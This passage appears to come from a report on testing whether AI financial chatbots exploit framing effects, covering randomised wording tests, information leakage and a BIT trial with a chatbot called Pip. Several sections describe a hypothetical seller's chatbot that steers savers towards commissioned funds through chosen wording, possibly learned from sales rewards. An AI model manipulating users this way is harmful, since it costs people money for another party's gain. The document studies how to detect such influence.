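This is why the minimum cannot be used to compare people with and without advice. Suppose that 90 savers in every 100 really prefer the share fund, and that the other 10 always buy bonds, as they should:

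| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Choose shares under the wording about years without a loss | 50% | 90% |
| Choose shares under the wording about losses | 50% | 70% |
| Presentation effect | 0 points | 20 points |
| Minimum mean error that the tester can prove | 0% | 10% |
| Actual mean error | 40% | 10% |

Without advice, 40 in 100 savers wrongly buy bonds under either wording. With advice, none choose wrongly under one wording and 20 in 100 do under the other, a mean error of 10%. The advice has made choices more sensitive to wording, and the minimum error that the tester can prove has risen from zero to 10%, but the actual error has fallen by 30 percentage points. A tester who took the higher minimum as proof of more error would wrongly reject advice that helped savers.

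### Why the presentation must be randomised

The same record of choices fits many different accounts of the person who made them. This makes it difficult to replace the experiment with a search of the chatbot's logs for signs of bias, though a search would take less work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a set of preferences plus a method of turning preferences into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any preferences, some method would produce that behaviour from those preferences. A man who always buys bonds may want bonds and choose well. He may also want to avoid bonds and always choose the opposite of what he wants, or have no preferences and buy bonds by reflex.

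Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, the usual reason for rejecting such odd accounts, can't rule them out here, because some of the absurd accounts are among the simplest. Reversing both the preferences and the method also gives an account about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

An invariance test assumes that the preferences of the students in the disease problem concern what happens to the 600 people, not the words used to describe it. Someone could insist that the students really did prefer the programme with the certain outcome when it was described in terms of lives saved and the gamble when it was described in terms of deaths, and no choice they made could refute this.

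Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a more specific result about people who learn from experience. Their imaginary user chooses repeatedly between options that each succeed or fail with a fixed probability, and comes to favour those that seem to do well. An unbiased user perceives every outcome correctly. A user with a "static" bias perceives a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, this user perceives a success rate of

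ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a saver recognises all her good months but mistakes half of the bad ones for good ones, so u = 1 and v = 0.5. A fund that has good months 40% of the time seems to her to have them 70% of the time, since 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Suppose also that an unbiased saver has funds that really do perform as well as the first saver's funds seem to. If the two savers start with the same expectations and learn by the same rule, they are equally likely to make any given series of choices. Someone who sees only those choices can therefore only guess which saver is biased, however long the record. In simulations with records of up to 800 choices, standard statistical classifiers were right about 50% of the time.

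Biechy and colleagues propose intervening to tell biased users from unbiased ones. Their method works for confirmation bias, which in their model makes people discount bad results from an option they already expect to do well. The observer makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types well. However, forced failures do not help detect a static bias that overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. It is also unknown whether confirmation bias could be detected without intervening. The experiments involved no human users, and Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people and that nobody should fabricate outcomes.

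Their theorem is about misperceived outcomes, so it does not by itself show that a test of wording must be randomised, but a simpler argument does. Suppose 100 cautious savers ask about losses, 100 bold savers ask about years without a loss, and the chatbot repeats each saver's wording. Eighty cautious savers and 30 bold savers buy bonds. The logs show a gap of 50 percentage points between the wordings, but the savers' existing preferences may account for all of it.

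If the tester instead tosses a coin to decide which wording each saver reads, both groups will have roughly the same mix of cautious and bold savers. If wording has no effect, about 55% of each group will buy bonds. A difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. Randomizing the wording is a much milder intervention than forcing failures, since every saver still reads true statements. For premise 3, the tester also needs the difference in violation.

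### Evidence that the shift serves someone else

A shift towards bonds that earns the company money is weak evidence for premise 4, because almost any shift between two funds benefits whoever sells the fund that savers move to. A better test changes only the adviser's interest, with the company earning its commission on bonds for a random half of savers and on shares for the other half. A chatbot that favours bonds for reasons unrelated to the commission will give both halves the same advice. If the advice favours whichever fund earns the commission, more savers will buy bonds in the half where bonds earn it.

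The tester must also show that the shift works through a bias. Suppose the chatbot uses the loss wording in 80% of replies when bonds pay the commission and in 30% when shares do, and that in a separate randomised test the loss wording raises bond purchases by 20 percentage points. The change in wording then accounts for 0.5 × 20 = 10 points of the shift, provided the chatbot doesn't reserve the loss wording for the people most sensitive to it. If bond purchases differ by 25 points between the two commission arrangements, the other 15 points come from something else, such as a stronger recommendation or a false claim.

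Research on human advisers shows why the adviser's interest is worth testing. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar (2010) sent trained people posing as clients, with randomly assigned portfolios, to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some posed as clients who had put 30% of their money into a fund that had recently done well and wanted others like it. This habit, called chasing returns, earns advisers repeated fees. Others posed as clients who held cheap, diversified index funds. The advisers broadly supported chasing returns and tried to move clients out of index funds and into actively managed ones, as self-interest would predict.

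A third group held 30% of their portfolio in their employer's shares. Selling some of these shares would have reduced the client's risk and earned the adviser fees, yet advisers did not actively discourage holding them. Mullainathan and colleagues suggest that criticizing a client's employer could have hurt the adviser's credibility. So an adviser can leave a bias uncorrected even when correcting it would earn fees.

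That experiment varied the client's portfolio but not the adviser's pay. A change in Indian regulation came closer to varying the adviser's financial interest. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, found that life insurance agents overwhelmingly recommended dominated products that paid them high commissions. When a new rule required agents to disclose the commission on one product, they recommended other high-commission products that the rule did not cover.

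Bad advice that pays the adviser can be sincere. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, compared Canadian advisers' own investments with their clients'. The advisers traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds for themselves too, and earned net returns of about −3% a year, similar to their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they had not been doing it just to persuade clients. Such an adviser passes on his own mistakes, but a firm that hired him because those mistakes were profitable might still be exploiting his clients.

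A tester can ask an AI adviser the same question again and change only its instructions about whose interests to serve. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes an experiment of this type, in which 1,035 people talked to assistants with either harmful or prosocial hidden incentives.

### Whether the adviser has to intend it

A chatbot doesn't spend the commission it earns, so it is unclear what it means for its advice to serve the seller's end. On one view, exploitation requires intent. Franklin and colleagues favour including intent in the definition of manipulation because it separates purposeful from incidental manipulation. Under the definition they use, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Without an intent requirement, a model that had picked up gloomy wording from old newspapers might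 count as exploiting savers just because its owner sold bonds.

On the other view, an objective that rewards the shift is enough for exploitation. A company might train its chatbot by rewarding replies that lead to a sale. If the loss wording sells more, the training will make it more common, even if nobody at the company chose it and the model does no planning. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a video recommendation system trained to maximise engagement could draw people into a long series because they are reluctant to waste the time they have already spent on it. They would lose the same hours whether or not anyone planned this.

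But Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never learn to act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little training. They also warn that models can learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human writing, without any reward for manipulation.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on European law, proposes attributing intention to an AI on the basis of its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the foreseeable effects. Foreseeability resembles the legal standard of negligence. A company that knew the loss wording was increasing bond sales and left it in place could not excuse itself by saying that the model had no plan.

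Intent may also be testable from behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) infers a system's intentions from how it adapts when circumstances change, without needing to know its goals. A tester could tell the pension chatbot that a saver's purchase is already final, so its wording can no longer affect the commission. If the chatbot then stops using the loss wording, that is evidence it had been using it to influence sales. The method works better on systems that pursue a goal reliably than on systems that behave erratically.

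The less demanding view seems right for a charge of exploitation, because a reward for favouring the seller is enough to explain why the advice does so. Intent matters more for deciding who is to blame. Switching the commission to a different product can help to distinguish intent from a habit produced by the reward. If the tester tells the chatbot that shares now pay commission, and its wording changes at once, it is adapting its replies to a goal, which comes close to intent. If the wording changes only after the company retrains the model to sell shares, the reward produced the habit, and the model need not have planned anything. If the wording stays the same after both changes, the commission probably doesn't explain it, even if the company has been making money from it.

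## Whether two presentations really say the same thing

A charge of exploitation depends on both presentations giving a person the same relevant information. The pension savers get equivalent figures either way, since 5 years with a loss out of 20 leaves 15 without one. But a saver who reads about the 5 bad years also learns that her adviser chose to mention those rather than the 15 good ones, and she may reasonably wonder why.

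### What the choice of wording gives away

People tend to call a glass at the halfway mark half full if it was empty before and half empty if it was full before, so the phrase is a clue to the glass's past. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call this information leakage. Two wordings are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They argue that a test of rationality needs a stricter standard, information equivalence, which requires that a listener can't infer anything relevant to her choice from which wording the speaker picked.

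The condition is easy to write down. Let "A" and "B" be the two wordings, and let C be some fact that matters to the choice. If

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C),

so that speakers use "A" more often when C is true, then it follows from Bayes' rule that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B").

For example, let C be the fact that 5 losing years in 20 is more than most share funds have. Suppose half of all funds are worse than usual, and advisers use the loss wording for 70% of those funds and 30% of the others. A saver who reads the loss wording should then estimate a 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 70% chance that her fund is worse than usual. If she reads about years without a loss, her estimate should be 30%. She should therefore not treat the two statements alike, even though both are true and they are logically equivalent.

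An experiment described in Sher and McKenzie's *Framing effects and rationality* suggests that speakers do behave like this. People rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had one with five white sides and one black. The dice were secretly weighted, some towards the rare colour and others towards the common one. Among people who rolled black three times, 83% reported the number of black results if black was the rare colour on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common one. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected.

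Listeners pick up on the habit. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. People asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the glass that had started full. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

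A speaker's wording can also reveal an opinion. In another experiment, people read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless, with the same proportion of successful projects in both versions. They then described the team to a supervisor, giving either its success rate or its failure rate. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to give the success rate. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a favourable wording works as an implicit recommendation.

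None of this proves that such inferences cause people's choices to differ between wordings. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested that in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* by varying the inference while keeping the wording the same. They first had 414 students imagine recruiting a basketball player. Students who read that he had made 40% of his shots rated his value at 4.93 out of 10 on average, while those who read that he had missed 60% rated it at 3.42. Other students read one of the two wordings and estimated how a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that a typical player makes 42% of his shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%. Leong and colleagues then passed each estimate to a new student, who read that the player had made 40% and missed 60%. Students given an estimate from the "made" group rated the player at 5.50, while those given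 one from the "missed" group rated him at 4.46. Although these students all read the same wording, the gap between their ratings was about two-thirds as large as the gap between students who had read different wordings.

The inference alone can therefore produce a presentation effect. The experiment probably overstates its usual strength, because the students had to write down an estimate and had read that the player's record was "quite unusual", which pushed their guesses away from 40%.

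In a second experiment, with 364 people online, Leong and colleagues predicted that basketball experts would respond less to the wording because they already know what a typical player achieves. For a player who made 60% of his free throws, the estimated gap between wordings was 2.27 points among people who got every question wrong on a basketball quiz and 0.56 among those who got every question right. For a medical treatment, where basketball knowledge doesn't help, the gap was about 2.4 points for both groups. However, in a later analysis by sex, only the women showed the predicted pattern, and the men showed no effect of wording at any level of knowledge.

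### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel (2014) suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" in the disease problem as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the two versions describe different programmes. The first might save more than 200 people and the second might save fewer, so it is sensible to prefer the certain programme only in the first version.

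Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of his participants chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 26% did when they read about deaths, a difference of 32 percentage points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, which halved the difference to 16 points. But each version had only about 38 readers, and a reduction of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

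*Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post by Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson on the blog Data Colada, reports a repeat of the experiment with about 98 people per version. They still found a strong effect with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent classes, which had 250 students in total, 63% chose the certain programme when the text described lives saved and 25% when it described deaths. Mandel replied on his own website, disputing points about both the replication and the wider issues.

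In another of his experiments, Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers. Most had read them as "at least", and only these people showed the usual effect. That fits his account, but he did not randomly assign people to a reading. Those who took "200" to mean exactly 200 may have read the problem more carefully, and careful readers might have been less swayed by the wording anyway. The experiments that add "exactly" are better evidence, and those with larger samples suggest that the "at least" reading explains only a small part of the effect, if any.

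Information leakage may explain more of it, though Sher and McKenzie say they do not know. They gave people a complete description of both programmes, asked which one they preferred, and then had them describe the choice to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So a committee member who reads "200 people will be saved" has some reason to think the writer favours that programme. But most people described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, whichever programme they preferred. The standard disease problem uses only one or the other throughout, and it is unclear what a reader could infer from that wording.

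### When the speaker is an adviser

People have even more reason to read meaning into presentation when it comes from someone they have asked for advice. If a chatbot lists surgery before radiotherapy and monitoring, a patient may assume that it put the best option first, as many lists do. If a pension app has already ticked the bond fund, a saver may take the tick as a suggestion. In *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) attribute part of the power of defaults to this kind of inference. Their four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving found that people see the default as the recommended course of action. Druckman (2001) came to a similar view of political opinion, concluding that citizens mostly use frames competently, despite isolated cases of incompetence.

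A chatbot's mention of losses is evidence that a fund does worse than most only if the chatbot's wording varies with the facts. A model trained on human writing may have picked up the human habit of mentioning losses more often for such funds. To check, a tester can describe the same fund to the chatbot many times, say in half the conversations that most funds do better and in the other half that most do worse, and count how often it mentions losses. If the chatbot merely repeats the user's wording, that wording depends on her question and reveals nothing about the fund, so a saver who takes it as a warning is making an understandable mistake.

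Leakage undermines the claim that a presentation effect proves error. The calculation that put the mean error rate at half the presentation effect or more depends on the same share of people really preferring each option under both wordings. If the loss wording is evidence that a fund is worse than usual, more of the savers who read it will have good reason to prefer bonds. A 10-percentage-point gap between the wordings may then involve no error.

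The adviser may still be at fault. Suppose the company earns its commission on bonds, and its chatbot uses the loss wording for every share fund, good or bad, so that the wording is no evidence about any particular fund. A saver who doesn't know about the commission will still raise her estimate of the probability that the fund is worse than usual from 50% to 70%, as she should if the adviser were honest. The company has steered her towards the product it wants to sell by abusing a reasonable assumption about how advisers talk. If exploitation has to work through a cognitive bias, this isn't exploitation. It is closer to misleading her by implication, though she may lose just as much money.

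Choosing words in this way takes no special skill. Sher and McKenzie told people to persuade somebody to pick either the certain programme or the gamble in the disease problem. Those arguing for the certain programme used the "saved" wording more often than those arguing for the gamble. Sher and McKenzie warn that the task was artificial and that people may word things differently in ordinary conversation.

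Comparing people who have AI advice with people who don't may not remove the problem. If savers infer as much from a printed sheet as from a chatbot, the effect of the inference cancels out when the two groups' violations are compared. But they may reasonably infer more from a chatbot whose advice seems tailored to their circumstances. The presentation effect would then be larger with the chatbot, even if its users were no more biased than the other group.

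### Making the two versions equivalent

The most direct remedy is to tell people that a coin toss decided the wording. Speakers who toss a coin use "A" equally often whether or not C is true, so a listener can learn nothing about C from it. Randomising the wording without telling participants is not enough, because they will still assume that somebody chose it for a reason. Leong and colleagues think that people make these inferences largely without noticing, so participants may continue to make them even when they know about the coin. Any effect that remains is harder to defend, because the wording is no longer evidence of anything and the participants know it.

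A tester can also state the fact that people would otherwise have to guess from the wording. A saver who reads that most share funds lost money in 5 of the last 20 years does not have to infer whether her fund is typical. Stating the fact removes the need to guess for everyone, as basketball knowledge seems to have done for some of the people in the second experiment by Leong and colleagues. The wording may still reveal the adviser's opinion.

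Another option is to state both complements, as in "lost money in 5 years and avoided a loss in 15". This also deals with the "at least" reading, because 200 saved and 400 dead account for all 600 people. But it leaves only the order of the figures to vary, which removes the difference the tester wanted to study, so it works best as a third version to compare with the other two. This third version is not a neutral midpoint, because in the basketball experiment, students who read both figures rated the player higher overall than students who read only one. Leong and colleagues also cite other research in which double wordings led to fairly favourable ratings.

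The tester might instead ask participants, after they have chosen, whether they consider the two versions equivalent. Almost anyone will agree that 5 years with a loss out of 20 means 15 without one, so a more useful question is whether an adviser would be hinting at something by using one version rather than the other. Someone who sees no such hint, but would still choose differently depending on the version, cannot easily defend the difference as a reasonable inference.

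Dropping everybody who says the versions differ can bias the result. For example, savers who bought bonds after reading about losses might defend their choice by saying the wording was a warning, while savers who bought shares see no difference. Dropping those bond buyers leaves too many share buyers in the loss group, so the presentation effect shrinks or disappears.

Researchers can avoid this by checking the pairs on different people before the experiment. One sample judges whether the versions are equivalent. Another plays the adviser. Its members get the full facts and a reason to like or dislike the fund, then choose a wording. If their opinion of the fund doesn't affect which version they choose, the pair is probably safe to use. The main experiment then uses only pairs that passed both checks, and keeps all its participants.

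### Whether inconsistency costs people anything

If people still choose differently after the tester has done all this, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig would question whether that matters. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), they argue that coherence is not a general standard of rationality, and that there is little evidence that violating it leaves people worse off.

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for such evidence. The classic argument is the money pump, in which a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A pays a little for each swap and repeats the cycle indefinitely. They found 107 articles on money pumps, none of which demonstrated that anyone had been exploited this way. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals like those of the casino gamblers, only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. They found hundreds of studies on framing but hardly any evidence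 of costs, apart from some negotiation exercises in which business students' results could count towards their grades. None of 200 publications on adding options to a menu showed a cost. They also asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples. Those who replied proposed ten studies, of which only one deserved a closer look.

The four studies of preference reversals used arbitrage, which means trading against someone's inconsistent prices. Suppose a woman prefers bet A to bet B but values A at 3 dollars and B at 5. The experimenter sells her B for 5 dollars, swaps it for A, and then buys A back for 3. She has lost 2 dollars and holds neither bet. In three of the studies, reversals fell sharply after repeated trades. The rate fell from 33% to under 5% after nine rounds in one study, and the number fell from 55 to 1 after three trades in another. In the third,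 only 2 of 54 people were still reversing after three rounds. The fourth study found no drop in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average cost of each one fell by 39%.

Coherent beliefs are not always more accurate. Arkes and colleagues describe a survey that asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about the blood test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their probability estimates did not correlate with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

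A sensible rule can even require inconsistency. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest takes an apple if there are two left in the basket but nothing if there is only one. He violates contraction independence, since removing an apple from the menu changes his choice between taking one and going without. He is also behaving well. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a woman buying a car, who takes the cheaper of any two unless the prices are within 1,000 dollars of each other, in which case she takes the safer. This is a better rule than always buying the cheapest. Yet it can lead her in a circle:

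| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

She picks A over B and B over C because they are safer, and C over A because it is 1,200 dollars cheaper.

Arkes and colleagues add that a lack of evidence of harm doesn't show that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or found none and failed to publish. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* makes the related point that violating a norm in a contrived experiment doesn't show that a person will do badly in her natural environment.

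Her rule serves her well if she comes across cars by chance. But a dealer who decides which two she sees can sell her whichever he likes, by showing her A and B to sell A, B and C to sell B, or A and C to sell C. Incoherence that is otherwise harmless may therefore lose people money when someone controls how the options are presented, and a chatbot that answers a saver's questions controls much of that presentation.

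The arbitrage experiments give this reply some support. Of the studies in the review, they come closest to testing exploitation by another party, and people did lose by their reversals before they learned to stop. They learned because the same trade was repeated within minutes and the loss was obvious. A saver may choose her pension fund only once and never find out what she would have chosen under the other wording, so she has no such chance to learn. A seller can still profit by exploiting many savers once each.

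Arkes and colleagues themselves describe a study in which presentation could do serious harm. Legal professionals and law students read realistic rape cases in which the only evidence against the defendant was a DNA match. When the DNA test's error rates were given as probabilities, 45% of the professionals found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the rates were given as counts of people. There were only 27 professionals, but the gap was larger among the students, at 55% against 33%. In a real trial, an expert witness would choose between these formats. Arkes and colleagues conclude that courts should use the same clear format for everybody, and so concede that consistency matters when the way other people present information decides what happens to a person.

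A seller's chatbot could plausibly profit from a saver's inconsistency over wording, but the evidence in the review doesn't show this. The arbitrage experiments dealt with prices for bets, the DNA study had no witness who stood to gain, and neither involved an AI. A tester should therefore treat a violation as a sign that whoever controls the presentation could change the choice, and look separately for evidence that somebody gains or loses by it.

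### Which changes of presentation are safest

Some changes in presentation give people much less to infer than others. Changes of unit are the safest to treat as equivalent, since anybody can multiply a monthly price by twelve. Changes to the menu of options are riskier. Leong and colleagues suggest that people treat the options on offer as a sample of what is normal, so even an option that nobody wants can be informative. Changes between gain and loss wordings are the most contestable, because people can draw several different inferences from them. The table runs from safest to most contestable, based on these arguments about inference rather than a measured comparison.

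| Change of presentation | What a sensible person might infer | How to limit the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Units, such as £30 a month or £360 a year | Very little, though a monthly price may suggest a monthly contract | State the length of the contract in both versions |
| Order of the options, announced as random | Nothing, if people believe the announcement | Let people shuffle the list themselves |
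| Choosing an option or naming its price | That it pays to start with a high price | Use a pricing rule that rewards honesty |
| Order of the options, unexplained | That the adviser put its favourite first | Announce that the order is random |
| Adding a dominated option | What the market usually offers | Describe the market in both versions |
| Default or starting position | That the adviser recommends it, or that switching is a nuisance | Say that a coin toss set it, and make switching free and easy |
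| Gain or loss wording | That the option is better or worse than usual, that the adviser likes or dislikes it, or that the number is a minimum | Give the typical figure, write "exactly", and say that a coin toss chose the wording |

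## Comparing people who have AI advice with people who do not

Once a tester has two presentations that give people the same information, four groups are enough for the basic experiment. One coin toss decides whether a person gets AI advice, and a second decides which presentation she sees. The tester then calculates the difference in violation:

D = (presentation effect with advice) − (presentation effect without advice).

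In the earlier example of savers choosing between a share fund and a bond fund, D was 20 percentage points. These percentages chose shares:

| | Wording about losses | Wording about years without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 60% |
| Chatbot | 40% | 70% |

Researchers usually estimate D with a regression, which also gives its margin of error and can adjust for things like age and income. Let Y be 1 if a saver buys shares and 0 if she buys bonds. Let A be 1 if she had advice, and F be 1 if she read about years without a loss. The regression is

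Y = a + bA + cF + d(A × F) + error.

The product A × F, called the interaction term, is 1 only for savers who had advice and also read about years without a loss. With the figures above, the coefficients are:

- a = 0.50, the share who buy shares with no advice and the loss wording
- b = −0.10, the change that advice makes under the loss wording
- c = 0.10, the presentation effect without advice
- d = 0.20, which is D.

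The term b is the effect of advice under only one wording, though it is easy to mistake for the effect of advice in general. Under the other wording, the effect is b + d, or +0.10. This chatbot moves savers 10 points away from shares under one wording and 10 points towards them under the other, so on average it appears to have no effect. A study that didn't vary the wording could miss the chatbot's influence or report only half of it.

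Another common mistake is to test the two presentation effects separately. If the effect is statistically significant without advice and just misses significance with it, that doesn't show that advice reduced it. Showing that requires a test of D itself, which takes many more people than testing one presentation effect.

### When D misleads

D can look like an improvement when advice has only reversed a bias. If an effect of 10 points in one direction becomes 10 points in the other, D is −20 points, although the wording matters as much as before. The effect of a decoy, a dominated option that a seller adds to make another option look better, can also reverse. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) describes a "repulsion effect", in which the decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. A tester should therefore report both presentation effects with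 their signs, and compare their sizes as well as subtracting them.

Advice can also appear to weaken an effect in percentage points but strengthen it in odds when nearly everyone chooses the same option. The odds are the share who choose an option divided by the share who don't, and many studies measure effects on the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Suppose a change of wording raises the share of patients choosing surgery from 50% to 60% without advice, and from 90% to 95% with it. In percentage points, advice halves the effect, from 10 to 5. But the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 without advice and from 9 to 19 with it, so the effect on the log-odds is larger with advice, at 0.75 rather than 0.41. Percentage points seem better for judging harm, because they are closer to a count of the people whose choice depends on the wording. Log-odds are more useful for asking whether the wording still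 has as strong an influence on people who have nearly made up their minds.

When everyone chooses the same option, their choices can't reveal any influence on them. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a framing test of an AI model called Jev, in which all 1,000 of the model's answers favoured the certain option, whichever wording it received. Yet the loss wording lowered the probability the model gave to the risky option by about 11 points on average. A tester can ask human participants which option they prefer and how strongly.

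A smaller presentation effect does not prove that people are reasoning better. Suppose a chatbot recommends bonds to everyone, a share s of savers follow the advice, and the rest choose as they would have done alone. If the savers who follow the advice would otherwise have been as sensitive to wording as the rest, the presentation effect shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size. When half of the savers follow the advice, a 10-point effect falls to 5 points, even if bonds are a bad choice for all of them.

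### The Behavioural Insights Team trial

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy specialising in human behaviour, ran an experiment of this kind on adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) analyses the answers of 3,793 people, whom it had randomly assigned to four groups:

- The "no AI" group answered the questions by themselves.
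- The "optional" group could click to chat with Pip, a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.
- The "shown" group had to send Pip at least one message before answering, with "Can you help me with this question?" already typed in for them.
- The "reflective" group also had to send a message, but their version of Pip had instructions to help them think the problem through without telling them the answer.

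Everybody answered the same series of questions, and each question had two versions, which BIT also assigned at random.

The hotel question tested the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of money already spent. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and that the local library then offered them a better room for free. Half had already paid a non-refundable £300. The others had paid a non-refundable £30 and owed another £270 on the day. (Americans saw the same figures in dollars.)

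The taxi question tested outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out. An accurate app reported that 15% of drivers who took an express route to the airport arrived late, compared with 11% of those who took an industrial route. Participants imagined taking the industrial route. Half read that their passenger caught the flight, and half read that he missed it. Participants then chose a route for the next trip.

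In the births question, participants said whether more or fewer than a given number of babies, either 100 or 50,000, are born in the United States each day, and then gave their own estimate. The text said that the given number was random. The magazine question offered an online subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half of the participants could also choose print alone for $125.

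These are the differences between the two versions in each group, calculated from BIT's regressions:

| Difference between the two versions | No AI | Optional | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel: extra share keeping the hotel after paying £300 | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Taxi: extra share choosing the express route after a missed flight | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
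| Births: increase in the median estimate after the higher number | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |
| Magazine: fall in the share choosing online only when print alone is available | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |

In the shown group, Pip's advice cut the hotel effect by 13 points and the taxi effect by 22, and nearly removed the effect of the random number. It increased the magazine effect by about 20 points. All four changes were significant at the 1% level, but the estimates are not very precise. The 95% confidence interval for the hotel reduction runs from about 5 to 21 points. The hotel effect was also smaller when measured in odds. Paying the larger fee multiplied the odds of keeping the hotel by about 3.7 without AI and 2.5 in the shown group.

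None of these changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the reflective group. In the optional group, only the changes for births and the magazine were.

BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) points out that people in the shown group would have seen the correct number of births, about 9,900 a day, in the chat. This explains their median estimates of about 8,800 after the low number and 9,700 after the high one. The reflective version of Pip did not supply the figure, and its users were nearly as easy to anchor as people with no AI. So this part of the trial shows that a chatbot can replace a guess with a fact, but it is poor evidence about questions with no fact to look up, which are the ones invariance tests are for.

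The two versions of the hotel question also differ in content. Someone who has paid £300 can keep the hotel at no further cost, while someone who has paid £30 must pay another £270. A club secretary who slightly prefers the hotel, perhaps because she has already sent out the address, could reasonably keep it in the first case and give it up in the second, so some of the 29 points may reflect good sense. A better test would leave the same amount to pay in both versions. The taxi versions also differ in content, because a missed flight is one more piece of evidence about the route, but a single journey should hardly outweigh an accurate record of many journeys.

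BIT also asked whether it is morally acceptable to kill one person to save five. Without AI, the share who approved was about 71 percentage points higher for switching a train onto another track than for pushing a man off a bridge. The gap was 14 points smaller in the reflective group, perhaps because Pip made people consider how similar the two cases are. But BIT notes that the cases differ under Kant's ethics, because pushing the man treats him as a means. People can therefore judge them differently without violating invariance.

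At the end, BIT took the AI away and gave everybody two new questions. One was about gym memberships and included a decoy in half of the cases. The other was about whether to see a film with very bad reviews, with or without a ticket already paid for. The sunk cost and decoy effects did not differ significantly between the four groups, so there was no sign that people had learned a good or bad habit from Pip's advice a few minutes earlier. With only one new question per bias, though, the trial could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

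The report contains some errors. It lists 1,072 people in the optional group as finishing and 1,081 as remaining after BIT removed the fastest 5%, which is impossible. The 1,081 figure also makes the four groups add up to 3,856 people instead of 3,793. Reading it as 1,018 fixes both problems, so somebody probably swapped two digits. A slide gives the remaining effect on the shown group's birth estimates as 2,000, but the regression table implies about 840. In the same table, the label for the taxi question implies that a missed flight made people less likely to choose the express route, the opposite of what the text reports. These errors don't change the broad results, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

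### What happened with the magazine

The magazine question comes from an experiment by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely that used real subscription offers from *The Economist*. According to Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, 32% of his students chose the print and online subscription when the only alternative was online access. When he added a print-only subscription at the same price as print and online together, nobody chose it, but the share choosing print and online rose to 84%. This violates regularity because adding an option increased the share of an existing one.

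BIT did not find the decoy effect in the group without AI, where adding a print-only option did not increase the share choosing print and online. Devine et al. (2025) report that concerted attempts to replicate the effect succeeded only in stylised laboratory settings that described the options with numbers.

So the "10 points" in the table needs careful reading. BIT's regression measures the fall in the share choosing the cheap online subscription. That share falls whenever somebody switches to either of the expensive options, including the decoy itself. In Ariely's experiment this made no difference, because nobody chose the decoy. In BIT's trial it matters a lot, as these approximate shares from the regression show:

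| | No AI | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Online only, without the decoy | 78% | 85% |
| Online only, with the decoy | 68% | 55% |
| Print and online, without the decoy | 22% | 15% |
| Print and online plus print alone, with the decoy | 32% | 45% |

Without AI, the share choosing print and online started at 22% and did not rise, so at least 10% of people must have chosen print alone when it was available. They paid the full price without getting online access. This choice may be a mistake, but it doesn't violate regularity.

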